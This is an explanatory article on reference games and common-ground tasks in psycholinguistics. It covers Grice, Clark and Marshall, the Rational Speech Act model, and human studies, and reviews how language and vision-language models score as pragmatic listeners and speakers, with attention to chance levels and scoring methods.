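# Reference games and private-versus-shared information tasks as tests of pragmatic reasoning in language models

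## What must a speaker and a listener know about each other to refer to something?

Reference games and private-versus-shared information tasks test pragmatic reasoning, which means using context and a partner's goals and knowledge to choose what to say or to work out what a speaker means by their words. In a reference game, a speaker describes one object among several and a listener tries to pick it out. In a private-versus-shared task, a participant has to distinguish what only one partner knows from what both know. Psycholinguists designed these tasks to study how people use language with a partner in mind, and since 2023 researchers have also given them to language models.

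Maria and Tom sit across from each other at a table with a white cup and a blue cup. Tom can see both, but a cereal box hides the blue one from Maria. When Maria says "Could you pass me the cup?", Tom passes the white one. Her words fit either cup, so Tom had to use the fact that she doesn't know the blue one is there. Ryskin et al. (2014) describe a laboratory version in which a listener hears "Pick up the duck" while looking at two ducks, only one of which the speaker can see.

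### Reference and implicature

Reference is the use of words to direct a listener to a particular thing, and a referring expression is the phrase a speaker uses to do it ("the cup", "that one", "Maria"). Researchers at first thought reference was simply a matter of uttering the right phrase. According to Clark and Bangerter (2004), in *Changing ideas about reference*, they came to see it as a cooperative process only after they moved from theorizing to laboratory experiments and fieldwork. A referring expression does not have to describe the thing it refers to. For example, one waiter can tell another that "the ham sandwich is sitting at table six" and mean the customer who ordered it.

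That example comes from *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (1981), a chapter by the psychologists Clark and Marshall that explains why reference requires knowledge about the partner. They start from the linguist John Hawkins's account of the word "the". In his account, a speaker who says "Bring me the apples" introduces some apples, directs the listener to look for them in a set of things the two of them share, and means all the apples in that set. "The apple" works only if the shared set holds exactly one. Tom's table has two cups, but only one is in the set he shares with Maria, so he can call it "the cup".

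Clark and Marshall amend this account so that the speaker and listener need not already share knowledge of the thing. A speaker can say "Please pass the salt" to someone who hasn't noticed any salt, and the request makes him look for it. Clark and Marshall require only that the speaker have good reason to believe that the listener can readily work out which thing she means and that its identity will then be shared knowledge. So Maria could refer to a cup that Tom had overlooked, but she could hardly refer to one she didn't know about, which is why Tom can rule out the blue one.

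Listeners also do this in ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He treats talk as a cooperative activity in which people expect each other to contribute what the exchange requires at that point, and he calls this the cooperative principle. Its more specific maxims are to give as much information as the purpose needs and no more, to say only what you believe and have evidence for, to be relevant, and to be clear. In one of his examples, a man beside a car that won't move says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner". She has not said that the garage is open, but her remark would be irrelevant unless she thought it was open, or at least might be, and had petrol to sell. The man assumes that she is trying to help, sees that she must think this, and takes her to mean it. Grice calls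 something a speaker conveys in this way, without saying it, an implicature.

According to Grice, a hearer relies on the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context and background knowledge. The last item on his list concerns knowledge about the partner: all of these are available to both people, and both know or assume this. For example, a driver who is told that there is a garage round the corner would have little reason to infer that it is open if he knew that the passer-by had never been in the town before.

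Another of Grice's examples applies to the cups. Two people are planning a trip through France, and one of them, who wants to visit a friend, asks where the friend lives. The other answers, "Somewhere in the South of France". That is less than the questioner needs, so the natural conclusion is that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, if Maria had known of two cups, "the cup" would have told Tom too little, and a cooperative speaker would have said "the white cup". So even if Tom had not noticed the cereal box, he could have guessed from her wording that she knew of only one. Listeners can infer what a speaker knows from her wording, as well as using what she knows to work out what she means.

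### Common ground

Common ground is the usual name for what both partners know and know each other to know. Private information, which psychologists also call "privileged ground", is what one partner knows and the other does not. The blue cup is Tom's private information. Bart Geurts gives another example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024). A pink marble in his pocket is part of the surroundings of every conversation he has, but it isn't part of the common ground until he reveals it.

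Stalnaker's *Common Ground* (2002) begins with the simple case in which common ground is just common belief. A proposition is common belief in a group if everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. A speaker presupposes whatever she believes to be common belief. She can be wrong, so two people in one conversation may have different ideas of their common ground. Stalnaker also allows people to take something for granted for the sake of the conversation without believing it. He traces this definition of common belief to David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) dealt with coordination. For example, two friends who must meet in New York without having agreed on a place will each go where they expect the other to go, which depends on where the other expects them to go, and so on.

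"Mutual knowledge" has two senses that are easy to confuse. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), it means only that each person knows something. For example, every student may arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, with each supposing she is the only one who knows. When one student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. Clark and Marshall use "mutual knowledge" for this stronger condition.

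Clark and Marshall argue that successful reference takes more than the speaker and listener both knowing the same fact. In their example, the Roxy cinema is holding a Marx Brothers festival. In the morning, Ann and Bob read the early newspaper together. It lists *A Day at the Races* for that night, but the late edition corrects this to *Monkey Business*. Ann then asks Bob, "Have you ever seen the movie showing at the Roxy tonight?", meaning *Monkey Business*. If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think she means *A Day at the Races*.

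Now suppose Bob also sees the correction and circles it in red. Ann later notices the correction and his circle, but realises that Bob can't know she has seen the correction. Both know which film is on, and Ann knows that Bob knows. Bob still misunderstands her question, because he thinks she is going by the early edition and asking about *A Day at the Races*.

Adding another level of knowledge still doesn't ensure that Bob will understand Ann. Suppose Ann sees the correction first and marks it in blue pencil, then watches, without Bob's noticing, as he finds her mark. She knows that he knows that she knows about the correction. But as far as Bob can tell, Ann believes he still expects *A Day at the Races*, so he may conclude that she chose her words for someone who expects that film. Clark and Marshall go on to a version with a mirror and give a general method for constructing a new failure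 after each added level, so no finite number of levels is enough to rule out misunderstanding.

This produces what they call the mutual knowledge paradox. If a speaker had to check infinitely many conditions, and each check took even a little time, she would never get to say "the movie", yet people choose such phrases in a few seconds.

One way out is to suppose that people check only the first few layers. Clark and Marshall think people do this occasionally, but doubt that it is the normal method. When they asked people what a phrase referred to in scenarios of this sort, the answers fitted such a procedure, and people had more trouble as the scenarios got more complicated. But even four layers involve 30 separate propositions for two people and 340 for four, by the count in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Clark and Marshall remark that statements past the fourth layer are very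 easy to lose track of. They also cite a study in which children described cartoons of people thinking about people thinking. At most half of the twelve-year-olds could handle the second layer in its reciprocal form, yet children of six to eight seem to use definite phrases properly much of the time. Clark and Marshall admit that this evidence is far from decisive, because the study required children to talk explicitly about thoughts.

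Their better argument is about evidence. Ann's best evidence that Bob knows that she knows about the correction would be that the two of them had read it together. That one event also supports every higher layer, so she has no reason to go through the layers at all.

Their answer to the regress, then, is that people look for a suitable basis, typically the open presence together of speaker, listener and thing. Ann and Bob sit at a table with a candle between them, and each sees the other looking at it. Ann assumes that they are looking at the same time, that Bob is paying attention, and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she draws. She can then infer any layer she likes, and so can he. Clark and Marshall adapt the general condition from Lewis. A state of affairs is a basis for mutual knowledge of some fact if

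- both people have reason to believe that the state of affairs holds,
- it indicates to both that each has reason to believe it holds, and
- it indicates the fact to both.

Ann need only store "we mutually know there is a candle here", and she can derive a particular layer if she ever needs it.

Seeing a thing together is the strongest basis for shared knowledge of it, and weaker bases require more assumptions. After Ann says "I bought a candle yesterday", she can refer to "the candle", provided that Bob understood her. Strangers who establish that they are both educated Americans can refer to George Washington and expect to be understood. Bases also combine. Once Ann has mentioned the candle, she can complain that "the wick" was broken, because everyone knows that candles have wicks.

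Geurts argues that infinite common ground need not take forever to check, since nobody has to verify the layers one by one and a very short formula can represent all of them. He sees a different problem. If common ground consists of beliefs, each partner must actually have infinitely many beliefs, and the arguments that people do are weak. On his reading, Lewis had already avoided this by talking about reasons to believe. A situation can give people reasons at every layer while they form actual beliefs at only the first few. This seems the most sensible position for anyone designing an experiment. The cup scene needs very little of the hierarchy anyway, because Tom only has to register that Maria doesn't know about the blue cup.

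### Three abilities

Theory of mind is psychologists' term for the ability to attribute knowledge, beliefs and goals to others and to use those attributions to predict and act. Someone can attribute a belief to another person without using it, and conversation adds a third element to these two.

Tom might be able to say, if asked, that Maria can't see the blue cup. This is knowing what a partner knows, the part closest to theory of mind in the narrow sense of attributing mental states.

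Tom might say so correctly and still reach for the blue cup. Using the knowledge to interpret or choose words is a separate ability with further demands, such as bringing the fact to mind at the right moment and setting aside one's own view of the table. In *The effects of memory demands on children's perspective-taking abilities*, Zhao, Wang and Apperly (2017) conclude that using theory of mind in communication takes much more than having the concepts. Their evidence comes from the director task, in which the participant sees objects that the person giving instructions cannot. Tom might also pass the white cup because it was nearer to Maria, without considering what she could see, so one right choice is poor evidence for either ability.

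Then Maria walks round the table and sees the blue cup. "The cup" is now ambiguous, so she and Tom should both change how they talk. People update their common ground constantly. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in communication*, compare conversation to a piano duet, in which the players have to stay coordinated from moment to moment. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), a speaker chooses her words based on the common ground so far, and once both partners accept that the listener has understood, that understanding becomes part of the common ground. Events can also add to common ground without anyone speaking. In Stalnaker's example, two people are in a room together when the lights go out. It immediately becomes common belief that the power has failed, and if they already shared the belief that the clocks stop in a power cut, it also becomes common belief that the clocks have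 stopped.

Updating, which some researchers call scorekeeping in dialogue, relies on theory of mind each time someone learns something, and at least as much on memory. If Clark and Marshall are right, people can often update by remembering who was present when something happened, without thinking about nested beliefs. A single test score for all three abilities doesn't show which one failed.

### Prompting and chance level

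A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A vision-language model also takes images as input. To test a model, a researcher gives it a written situation and question, called a prompt, and scores its reply. For the cups, the researcher might write that Maria sees a white cup, that Tom sees a white cup and a blue one, and that Maria asks Tom for the cup, and then ask which cup Tom should pass.

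Tom had to notice the cereal box and work out what it hid from Maria, but a text version of the scene tells the model what she sees. It may therefore barely test whether the model can work out what Maria sees, and mainly test whether it uses that information. In a longer test, the testing program normally resends the whole conversation at each turn, so the model has a record of who said what and has to use it.

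Scores are hard to interpret without the chance level, the average score from guessing. *Pragmatics in Language Grounding* (Fried, Tomlin and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference game in which the players see three colour swatches and one player describes one of them. A listener who picked at random would be right 33% of the time, so a model that scores 35% is barely better than guessing. With N equally likely choices, the chance level is 1/N. If the model is the speaker, this is the score it would get on average when its descriptions are so uninformative that the listener has to guess.

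A guesser gets 20 right on average over 60 rounds of the three-swatch game, but about one guesser in six gets 24 or more by luck, and fewer than one in a hundred gets 30 or more. A small test therefore can't reliably distinguish a weak ability from none.

Scores can also fall below chance. In a two-cup game, guessing earns half the points on average, but a listener who always reached for the cup the speaker couldn't see would earn none. A guesser would miss twenty rounds in a row only about once in a million attempts, so a score of zero over twenty rounds probably has a systematic cause, such as a consistent wrong rule or replies in a format the scoring program doesn't accept.

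## Why do psycholinguists use reference games, and what does a one-shot game measure?

Psycholinguists use reference games to test Grice's account of how listeners work out what speakers mean because the experimenter can settle beforehand what a recording of ordinary conversation leaves unclear. When someone in a recording asks for "the cup", a researcher can't be sure which cup she meant, what else she might have called it, or what she thought her listener knew.

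The experimenter picks the target, so there is normally a right answer to compare with the listener's choice. The experimenter also picks the other objects and often limits the speaker to a few words, which fixes what she could have said instead. Grice's inferences depend on these alternatives, which nobody can list in full for an ordinary conversation. For example, we infer from "Somewhere in the South of France" that the speaker doesn't know the town, because someone who knew it could have named it.

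Experimenters can test speaking and listening separately, with one group choosing words for a marked object and another choosing objects for a given word. They also decide what each partner knows. In the simplest games, both players see every object and know which words are available, so the only private information is which object the speaker means. For example, in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) told speakers that their partner knew which messages were available but not which object was highlighted.

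The formal structure of reference games comes from the signalling game, which Lewis described in *Convention* (1969). A sender knows which of several states of the world holds and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action, and both do well if the action suits the state. In a reference game, the state is which object the sender has in mind, and the action is picking an object. Both players score 1 if the receiver picks the right object and 0 otherwise. Lewis wanted to explain how signals could acquire meanings by convention, but players in a reference game use words that already have meanings, so researchers can study what the players convey beyond those meanings.

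In a one-shot game, the speaker sends the listener a single message, and in the strictest version each participant plays only one round. Participants then can't draw on earlier rounds, whereas partners who play repeatedly tend to settle on shared names for things. The drawback is that the game provides very little context. Michael Frank, who made the method popular, and his co-workers admitted that it "eliminates much (but hopefully not all) of the contextual details" behind pragmatic inferences, as quoted in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* (Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues, 2021).

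### The Rational Speech Act model

In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, Frank and Goodman (2012) turned Grice's account into a calculation for games of this kind. Researchers now call it the Rational Speech Act model, and some compare language models against it. The model describes three idealised people.

The literal listener knows only what the words mean. If a word w is true of |w| of the objects on display, she gives each of those objects the same probability:

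L₀(o | w) = 1/|w| if w is true of object o, and 0 otherwise

The pragmatic speaker wants the literal listener to find object o. The usefulness of a word, U, is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would pick o on hearing it, minus the cost D of saying it. The speaker chooses words according to their usefulness:

U(w, o) = log L₀(o | w) − D(w)

S₁(w | o) = exp(α·U(w, o)) / Σ exp(α·U(w′, o))

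The sum runs over all words w′ that are true of o. The speaker's rationality parameter is α. If α is 0, she picks a true word at random, and as α grows, she picks the most useful word more reliably.

The pragmatic listener hears the word and reasons backwards with Bayes' rule. For each object he multiplies the probability that the speaker would have used this word for it by P(o), the prior probability that she would talk about that object at all:

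L₁(o | w) = S₁(w | o)·P(o) / Σ S₁(w | o′)·P(o′)

The sum runs over all objects o′ on display. Frank and Goodman set α to 1 and gave all words the same cost. As they show in the *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), the speaker's probability of using a true word is then proportional to 1/|w|, so a word that fits one object is twice as likely as a word that fits two.

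Suppose the display holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". With α at 1, she chooses words with these probabilities:

| Object she means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The speaker says "blue". A literal listener cannot choose between the two blue objects. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle", while one who meant the blue square had no better word. If all three objects were equally likely to be the target, the pragmatic listener gives the blue square a probability of (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4.

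That preference is mild because a speaker with α = 1 says "blue" for the circle a third of the time. With α = 4, she does so only once in 17 times, and the listener's probability for the square rises to about 0.89.

The prior can outweigh the inference. If people expect a speaker to talk about the circle 60% of the time and about each of the other objects 20% of the time, a listener with α at 1 assigns the blue square a probability of only one in three. He reasons about the speaker as before but chooses the circle.

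### Frank and Goodman's experiment

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each person completed one trial with three objects, which varied in two of the features colour, shape and texture. The 206 speakers divided 100 points among the words someone might use for a marked object. The 263 listeners read that someone had used a word such as "blue" and divided their points among the objects. Another 276 people did the same after reading that the speaker had used a word they didn't know. Frank and Goodman used their answers as the prior, which they call salience.

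The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' average bets and at 0.99 with the listeners' bets, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Salience combined with the model of the speaker predicted the listeners' bets, but salience alone did not (its correlation was 0.19, which could easily be chance).

Part of this agreement requires no pragmatic reasoning. Anyone who knows what "blue" means will bet nothing on a green object, and everything on the blue one if there is only one. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation between the model and listeners' bets was 0.87. That is still high, but Frank and Goodman did not report how well a model would do if its listener used only word meanings and object salience, without reasoning about the speaker.

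### Simpler models

Sikos and colleagues made that comparison. They first sorted Frank and Goodman's displays. In about a third, the word fitted only one object. In about 40%, it fitted several objects that reasoning could not separate. Only about 17% were like the blue square example, where reasoning about the speaker favours one object.

They then ran new one-round experiments using pictures of items such as blue boots and green mitts. In the first, with 3,374 participants, the simple model correlated with listeners' choices at 0.89 and the Rational Speech Act model at 0.87. Excluding predictions of 0 and 100 lowered the correlations to 0.61 and 0.52. The simple model's lead was statistically significant in both comparisons.

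The speakers mostly chose the word that picked out a single object, as Grice would expect. Shown a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot, and asked to name the blue mitt, 94% said "mitt" and 6% said "blue". For the green boot, 90% said "green". Their choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.93, but two sets of numbers can correlate strongly without being close in value. With α at 1, the model predicts that a third of speakers would say "blue" for the mitt. With α at 4, it predicts the observed 6%.

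Speakers used "blue" for the blue boot 32% of the time and for the blue mitt 6% of the time. A listener who knew these rates, and had no other reason to prefer either object, should give the boot a probability of about 84%. But when listeners in the same experiment heard "blue", 49% chose the boot and 51% the mitt.

Later experiments gave less discouraging results. One told participants that they had to work with a partner to disarm a bomb a villain had planted in their city, and participants did rate this version as more engaging. Sikos and colleagues also discuss a replication by Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke with geometric shapes. The table shows how often listeners chose the object that reasoning about the speaker favours. Guessing between the two objects that fitted the speaker's message would give 50%.

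| Experiment | After a colour word | After a shape word |
|---|---|---|
| Qing and Franke, geometric shapes | 64% | 35% |
| Sikos and colleagues, experiment 1, pictures | 49% | 46% |
| Sikos and colleagues, experiment 2, pictures | 64% | 45% |
| Sikos and colleagues, experiment 2, geometric shapes | 56% | 45% |
| Sikos and colleagues, experiment 3, pictures and bomb story | 61% | 37% |

In the pooled data from the three picture experiments, listeners chose the favoured object about 60% of the time after a colour word, as the model predicts for equal priors and an α of 1. After a shape word they chose it about 43% of the time, which is below chance. The model doesn't account for this difference, since colour and shape words are equally informative in these displays. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun when someone names an object, so a bare "blue" is odd enough to make them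 think about why the speaker chose it.

In other displays, the object that stands out is not the one a listener would choose by reasoning about the speaker. Suppose there are two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word is "blue". A speaker who meant the mitt would have said "mitt", so she more likely meant one of the boots. But 79% of listeners in the first experiment chose the mitt, which stands out. The Rational Speech Act model also favours the mitt, because the mitt's measured salience outweighs the inference about the speaker. When Sikos and colleagues gave the model equal priors, its predictions for displays of this kind were almost exactly the opposite of what people chose. So the model's good fit to listeners' choices is sometimes evidence that they did not reason about the speaker.

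The right answer can also be unclear. Suppose a speaker sees a blue fish, a blue boot and a green boot, and says "blue" to mean the fish. "Fish" would have been clear, so a listener who assumes that she is cooperative will choose the blue boot, which is wrong if the scorer goes by what she meant. The scorer has to decide whether to reward listeners for recovering the speaker's intention or for drawing the most reasonable conclusion from her word.

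Sikos and colleagues suggest treating the model as a description of what an ideal listener should compute, which people often approximate with a simpler method, taking words literally and favoring salient objects. This is a reasonable reading, but it gives up the claim that many people took from the 2012 result, that listeners in one-shot games reliably reason about the speaker. The speakers' results don't have this problem, since speakers mostly chose the informative word.

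### Differences between individuals

If 60% of listeners in a one-round experiment choose the favoured object, everyone may have a slight preference for it, or a fifth of them may solve the problem every time while the rest guess. One answer per person can't distinguish these cases, so Franke and Degen gave each participant 66 rounds.

The objects were monsters and robots wearing hats or scarves, and the messages were pictures. The speaker could send a green monster, a purple monster, a red hat or a blue hat, but had no picture for "robot" or "scarf". In a simple trial, the speaker might send a red hat when both a robot and a green monster wear one. A speaker who meant the monster could have sent the green monster picture, but one who meant the robot had no other message, so the listener should choose the robot.

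In a complex trial, a purple monster and a green monster might both wear red hats, while a second purple monster wears a scarf. The speaker now has another possible message for each monster in a red hat, but only "green monster" would be unambiguous. A listener who hears "red hat" should therefore choose the purple monster wearing one. This trial has the same structure as the example with the blue square, the blue circle and the green square.

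Franke and Degen use simple and complex trials to distinguish three types of listener. A literal listener guesses on both. A listener who assumes the speaker picks a true message at random can solve the simple trials, because such a speaker would always send "red hat" for the robot but only half the time for the monster. This assumption doesn't help on complex trials, where a random speaker would send "red hat" equally often for both candidates. Solving those requires the full pragmatic listener of the Rational Speech Act model, who expects the speaker to avoid ambiguity.

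The 51 listeners Franke and Degen analysed averaged 77% on simple trials and 57% on complex ones. The Rational Speech Act model's predictions had a correlation of 0.997 with the averages for speakers and listeners together, but the model fitted individual listeners badly. Franke and Degen estimated that about 30% were literal listeners, 56% could solve only the simple trials, and 14% were full pragmatic listeners. Their data favoured a mixed population over one with 95% full pragmatic listeners by a factor of about 36 billion. Speakers were more alike, and about 84% fitted the model's pragmatic speaker.

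Averages can mislead in this way whenever people differ. Franke and Degen compare it to a group that looks risk-neutral on average because half its members seek risk and half avoid it.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A listener may score well on every simple trial without reasoning about the speaker. Mayn and Demberg (2023), in *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, repeated Franke and Degen's game and asked participants at the end to explain their choices on one simple and one complex trial. On the simple trial, 27.5% of the correct answers came from people who gave a reason other than the intended one, and most of them said that the object looked like the message. For example, the robot's hat faced the same way as the hat in the message, while the monster's faced the other way.

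Mayn and Demberg then swapped the pictures to see how much the drawings mattered. The speaker could now send "robot" and "scarf" but not "purple monster" or "blue hat". The logic of every trial stayed the same, but the advantage of simple over complex trials fell from 2.16 to 0.46 in log-odds (where 0 means no difference) and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

In another version, the speaker could send all six features, so that nobody could solve the simple trials by reasoning. Participants still chose the supposed target more often on those trials than on complex ones. Of the people who gave some other reason for their choice on a simple trial, 89% had chosen the target.

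In the last version they replaced the monsters with coloured shapes, and only one participant mentioned resemblance. The advantage of simple trials was 1.24, close to Franke and Degen's original 1.28, and people did better than chance on complex trials. These results support Franke and Degen's findings about the group, but give less support to their sorting of individuals, because with the original drawings people's scores were a poor guide to the strategies they reported.

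Mayn and Demberg acknowledge that people's explanations of their own choices are not fully reliable, and some participants may have guessed and thought of a good reason afterwards. But altering the drawings also changed the scores, and that result doesn't depend on anyone's explanation.

### Who solves the game?

Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game*, tested a much larger group with the coloured shapes. The 254 participants left after exclusions chose the target on 72% of simple trials and 62% of complex ones. About 34% resembled literal listeners, 26% solved only the simple trials, and 40% resembled full pragmatic listeners. Franke and Degen's figures for the same three groups were 30%, 56% and 14%, so estimates of how deeply people reason depend a good deal on the drawings, the sample and the method used to sort participants.

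Mayn and Demberg also had scores for 167 of these participants on tests of logical reasoning, theory of mind and working memory. For logical reasoning, participants solved visual pattern puzzles and answered trick questions, such as what place you are in after overtaking the runner in second place. For theory of mind, they answered questions about the characters in a Hemingway story and named emotions from photographs of eyes. For working memory, they recalled letters shown between sums and repeated digits backwards.

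Participants with better logical reasoning chose the target more often, as did those with better theory of mind. Mayn and Demberg found no evidence of an effect of working memory, but they could not rule one out. Their estimate was 0.06, with a plausible range from −0.10 to 0.22, and the top of that range equals their estimate for logical reasoning. The theory of mind result is what we would expect from Grice's account. The reasoning result makes scores harder to interpret, because a low score may come from difficulty with puzzles in general. Logical reasoning made more difference on the simple trials than on the complex ones.

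Some participants scored very low because they misunderstood the task. Twenty-five of the 300 recruits thought the limits on messages meant that the speaker couldn't be referring to certain objects, so they avoided the target on simple trials and chose it only 23% of the time. Another 15 thought a message such as "red" pointed to the only object that wasn't red, and they chose the target on only 15% of simple trials. Mayn and Demberg excluded both groups.

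### The case for an underlying ability

Duff, Mayn and Demberg (2026), in *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks*, argue that people have a general ability to reason about speakers, and attribute the poor scores to how people use that ability. In everyday life the inference seems easy. If a bakery sells apple pie, apple pie with a crumb topping and Black Forest cake, a customer who orders "apple pie" will get the plain one without discussion. Duff and colleagues propose that people start with the way of interpreting a message that takes the least effort, and put in more effort only when experience shows that they need to.

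A computer simulation of this idea gave players three strategies: choose an object that fits the message, choose one that fits it and fits no other message, or choose one that fits it and has no clearer message. The simulated players learned from failure which strategy was worth the effort, and their scores varied much as people's do.

Duff and colleagues then tested 149 people, who were told after each of 36 rounds whether they had been right. They also measured persistence by how long people kept working on unsolvable anagrams. More persistent people did better in the reference game, as the simulation predicted, although some details of its predictions were wrong.

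This plausibly explains why scores vary, but it is weaker evidence for the ability itself. Persistence helps with almost any puzzle, so the result would also make sense if complex trials were puzzles with little connection to ordinary talk. The bakery example doesn't rule this out, because it has the structure of a simple trial, which a listener can solve without expecting the speaker to be cooperative. Duff and colleagues conclude that reference games do not measure the ability directly. Between the first and last quarters of the game, their participants improved from 63% to 74% on simple trials but only from 56% to 59% on complex ones, even with feedback after every round.

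## How do language models perform in one-shot reference games?

As listeners in a simple reference game with pictures, the best language models tested so far pick out the target about as often as people do. Models did much worse as speakers in a 2025 test, where human listeners found the right object far more often from people's descriptions than from any model's. Scores in both roles depend on how researchers read the model's answer.

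### Probabilities and written answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Researchers can use these probabilities directly or score an answer the model writes.

Suppose a model is the listener in the game with the blue square, the blue circle and the green square. When it hears "blue", it gives the blue square a probability of 55% and the blue circle 45%, and it does the same on 100 similar displays. A researcher who always takes the most likely answer would score the model at 100%, while one who averages the probabilities of the correct answers would score it at 55%. A third researcher who samples five answers per display and takes the majority would score it at about 59%. If the model instead gave the square 45% and the circle 55%, the first method would score it at 0% and the second at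 45%.

The first method measures which answer the model prefers, and the second measures how strongly it prefers that answer. In the experiments by Sikos and colleagues, human listeners chose the favoured object about half the time. This model would therefore look like a perfect reasoner by the first method but much like a person by the second.

A model that writes its answer can reason first, but it can also break the required format or return nothing. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed list of answers always yields a choice, even if the model would have written something else. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long descriptions tend to score lower than short ones unless the researcher corrects for length.

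Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi (2024), in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs*, tested how much such choices matter. They described 100 displays like the one with the blue square, using only text. Each of 302 people played two rounds as speaker and two as listener. The researchers gave the same texts to GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible answer.

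GPT-3.5's probabilities for a particular display did not match the choices people made on that display. Its preferences varied widely from one display to the next, and it sometimes clearly favoured a word that people didn't. The Rational Speech Act model made the same prediction for every display, yet it was consistent with the human data even at the level of individual displays.

Whether GPT-3.5 matched people on average depended on how its results were averaged. Franke and colleagues averaged the raw scores, averaged the probabilities, and counted how often each type of answer was the most likely. All three methods could reproduce the speakers' choices, but only the count could also reproduce the listeners' choices, and only after a fitted parameter had pulled it towards an even split. But the count implies that everyone gives the same answer to the same display, which people didn't do,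 so Franke and colleagues call this fit "right for the wrong reasons". When applied to six versions of Meta's Llama 2, the count reproduced the speakers' choices with five versions and the listeners' with one.

These models are old, but the scoring problem doesn't depend on their age. Benchmarks commonly take the model's most likely answer, which hides how close the decision was.

### Listening

In a game with pictures, a vision-language model has to see the objects correctly before it can reason about the speaker. Junker, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Are Multimodal Large Language Models Pragmatically Competent Listeners*, tested this with recordings of two games between people. The speaker described one of three colour patches in one game and one of three grids, each made of nine coloured squares, in the other. The model received the three pictures side by side in a single image, along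 with the players' full written conversation, and had to say whether the target was on the left, in the middle or on the right. It wrote its most probable answer, and a program searched the text for the position.

The table gives the share of correct answers for some of the nine models and for the original human listeners. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The number after a model's name is how many billions of parameters (values adjusted during training) it has.

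| Listener | Colour patches | Colour grids |
|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro 1B | 36% | 33% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 80% | 38% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 83% | 45% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 88% | 67% |
| People | 90% | 93% |

Alibaba's largest Qwen model nearly matched people on patches but was 26 points behind them on grids. In one round, the speaker described the grid on the left by saying "the right bottom is a bright purplish blue". All eight models that Junker and colleagues show for this round answered "right". The models generally repeated whichever position word appeared in the conversation, confusing a position inside a grid with the position of the grid itself. This is a different failure from not reasoning about the speaker.

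Some of the patch rounds called for pragmatic reasoning. In one, "orange" fitted both the target and another patch, but a speaker who meant the other patch would more likely have called it "red". All four LLaVA models chose the wrong patch. Junker and colleagues did not score rounds like this separately from rounds where the description fitted only one patch, so the totals don't show how much of the models' success came from pragmatic reasoning.

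Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, tested newer models on the same grids. They showed the models only the speaker's first message and took the majority of five written answers. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was right 91% of the time, compared with 92% for people. The human listeners had more information, because they could ask questions and had played up to 60 rounds with the same partner. When the colours in the three grids were very different, GPT-5-mini scored 98% and people 97%. When the colours were close, it scored 87% and people 91%. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 71% on the full set of games, and the 7B version 52%.

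GPT-5-mini's figure comes from a sample of 500 rounds, but Ali and colleagues dropped 19 because the model returned empty answers. Counting those as errors would have made its score about 88%. Even so, it did far better on grids than any model in the earlier study. That study tested only models that researchers could run on their own machines, so some of the improvement may come from testing a commercial model.

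Ali and colleagues also told the models to ask a question whenever they were unsure. GPT-5-mini asked in 13% of rounds, and more often when the colours were similar. On the rounds where it asked, its accuracy in the first test had been only 71%, so it was asking roughly where it needed to. Qwen2.5-VL 72B asked in 24% of rounds, with no clear link to difficulty, and only 42% of its questions were relevant to the task. After a person answered them, its accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%.

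### Speaking

*Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?* (Jian and Siddharth, 2024), an early test of models as speakers, used only the probabilities that Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, gave to candidate descriptions. It compared these with the probabilities from a Rational Speech Act speaker who prefers short descriptions. The 2,940 games came from TUNA, a collection built for research on referring expressions. Each game listed the size, colour, type and orientation of seven pieces of furniture in words. There were about 130 candidate descriptions per game, some made by combining features according to rules and others taken from the phrases Llama was most likely to write.

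Llama and the Rational Speech Act speaker ordered the candidate phrases fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order. They agreed poorly on the probabilities, with a correlation of 0.30. Much of the agreement on order came from separating Llama's own phrases from the ones built by rule. Among its own phrases, Llama's ranking matched the Rational Speech Act speaker's much less well. Llama also tended to prefer descriptions that listed an object's features in full to shorter ones that were just enough to identify it. Jian and Siddharth found no clear evidence that the model was a good pragmatic speaker.

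This comparison included no human participants, so it measures how far the models are from a formula. People often give more detail than they need to, and a person who said "the large grey chair" when "the chair" was enough would also lose points.

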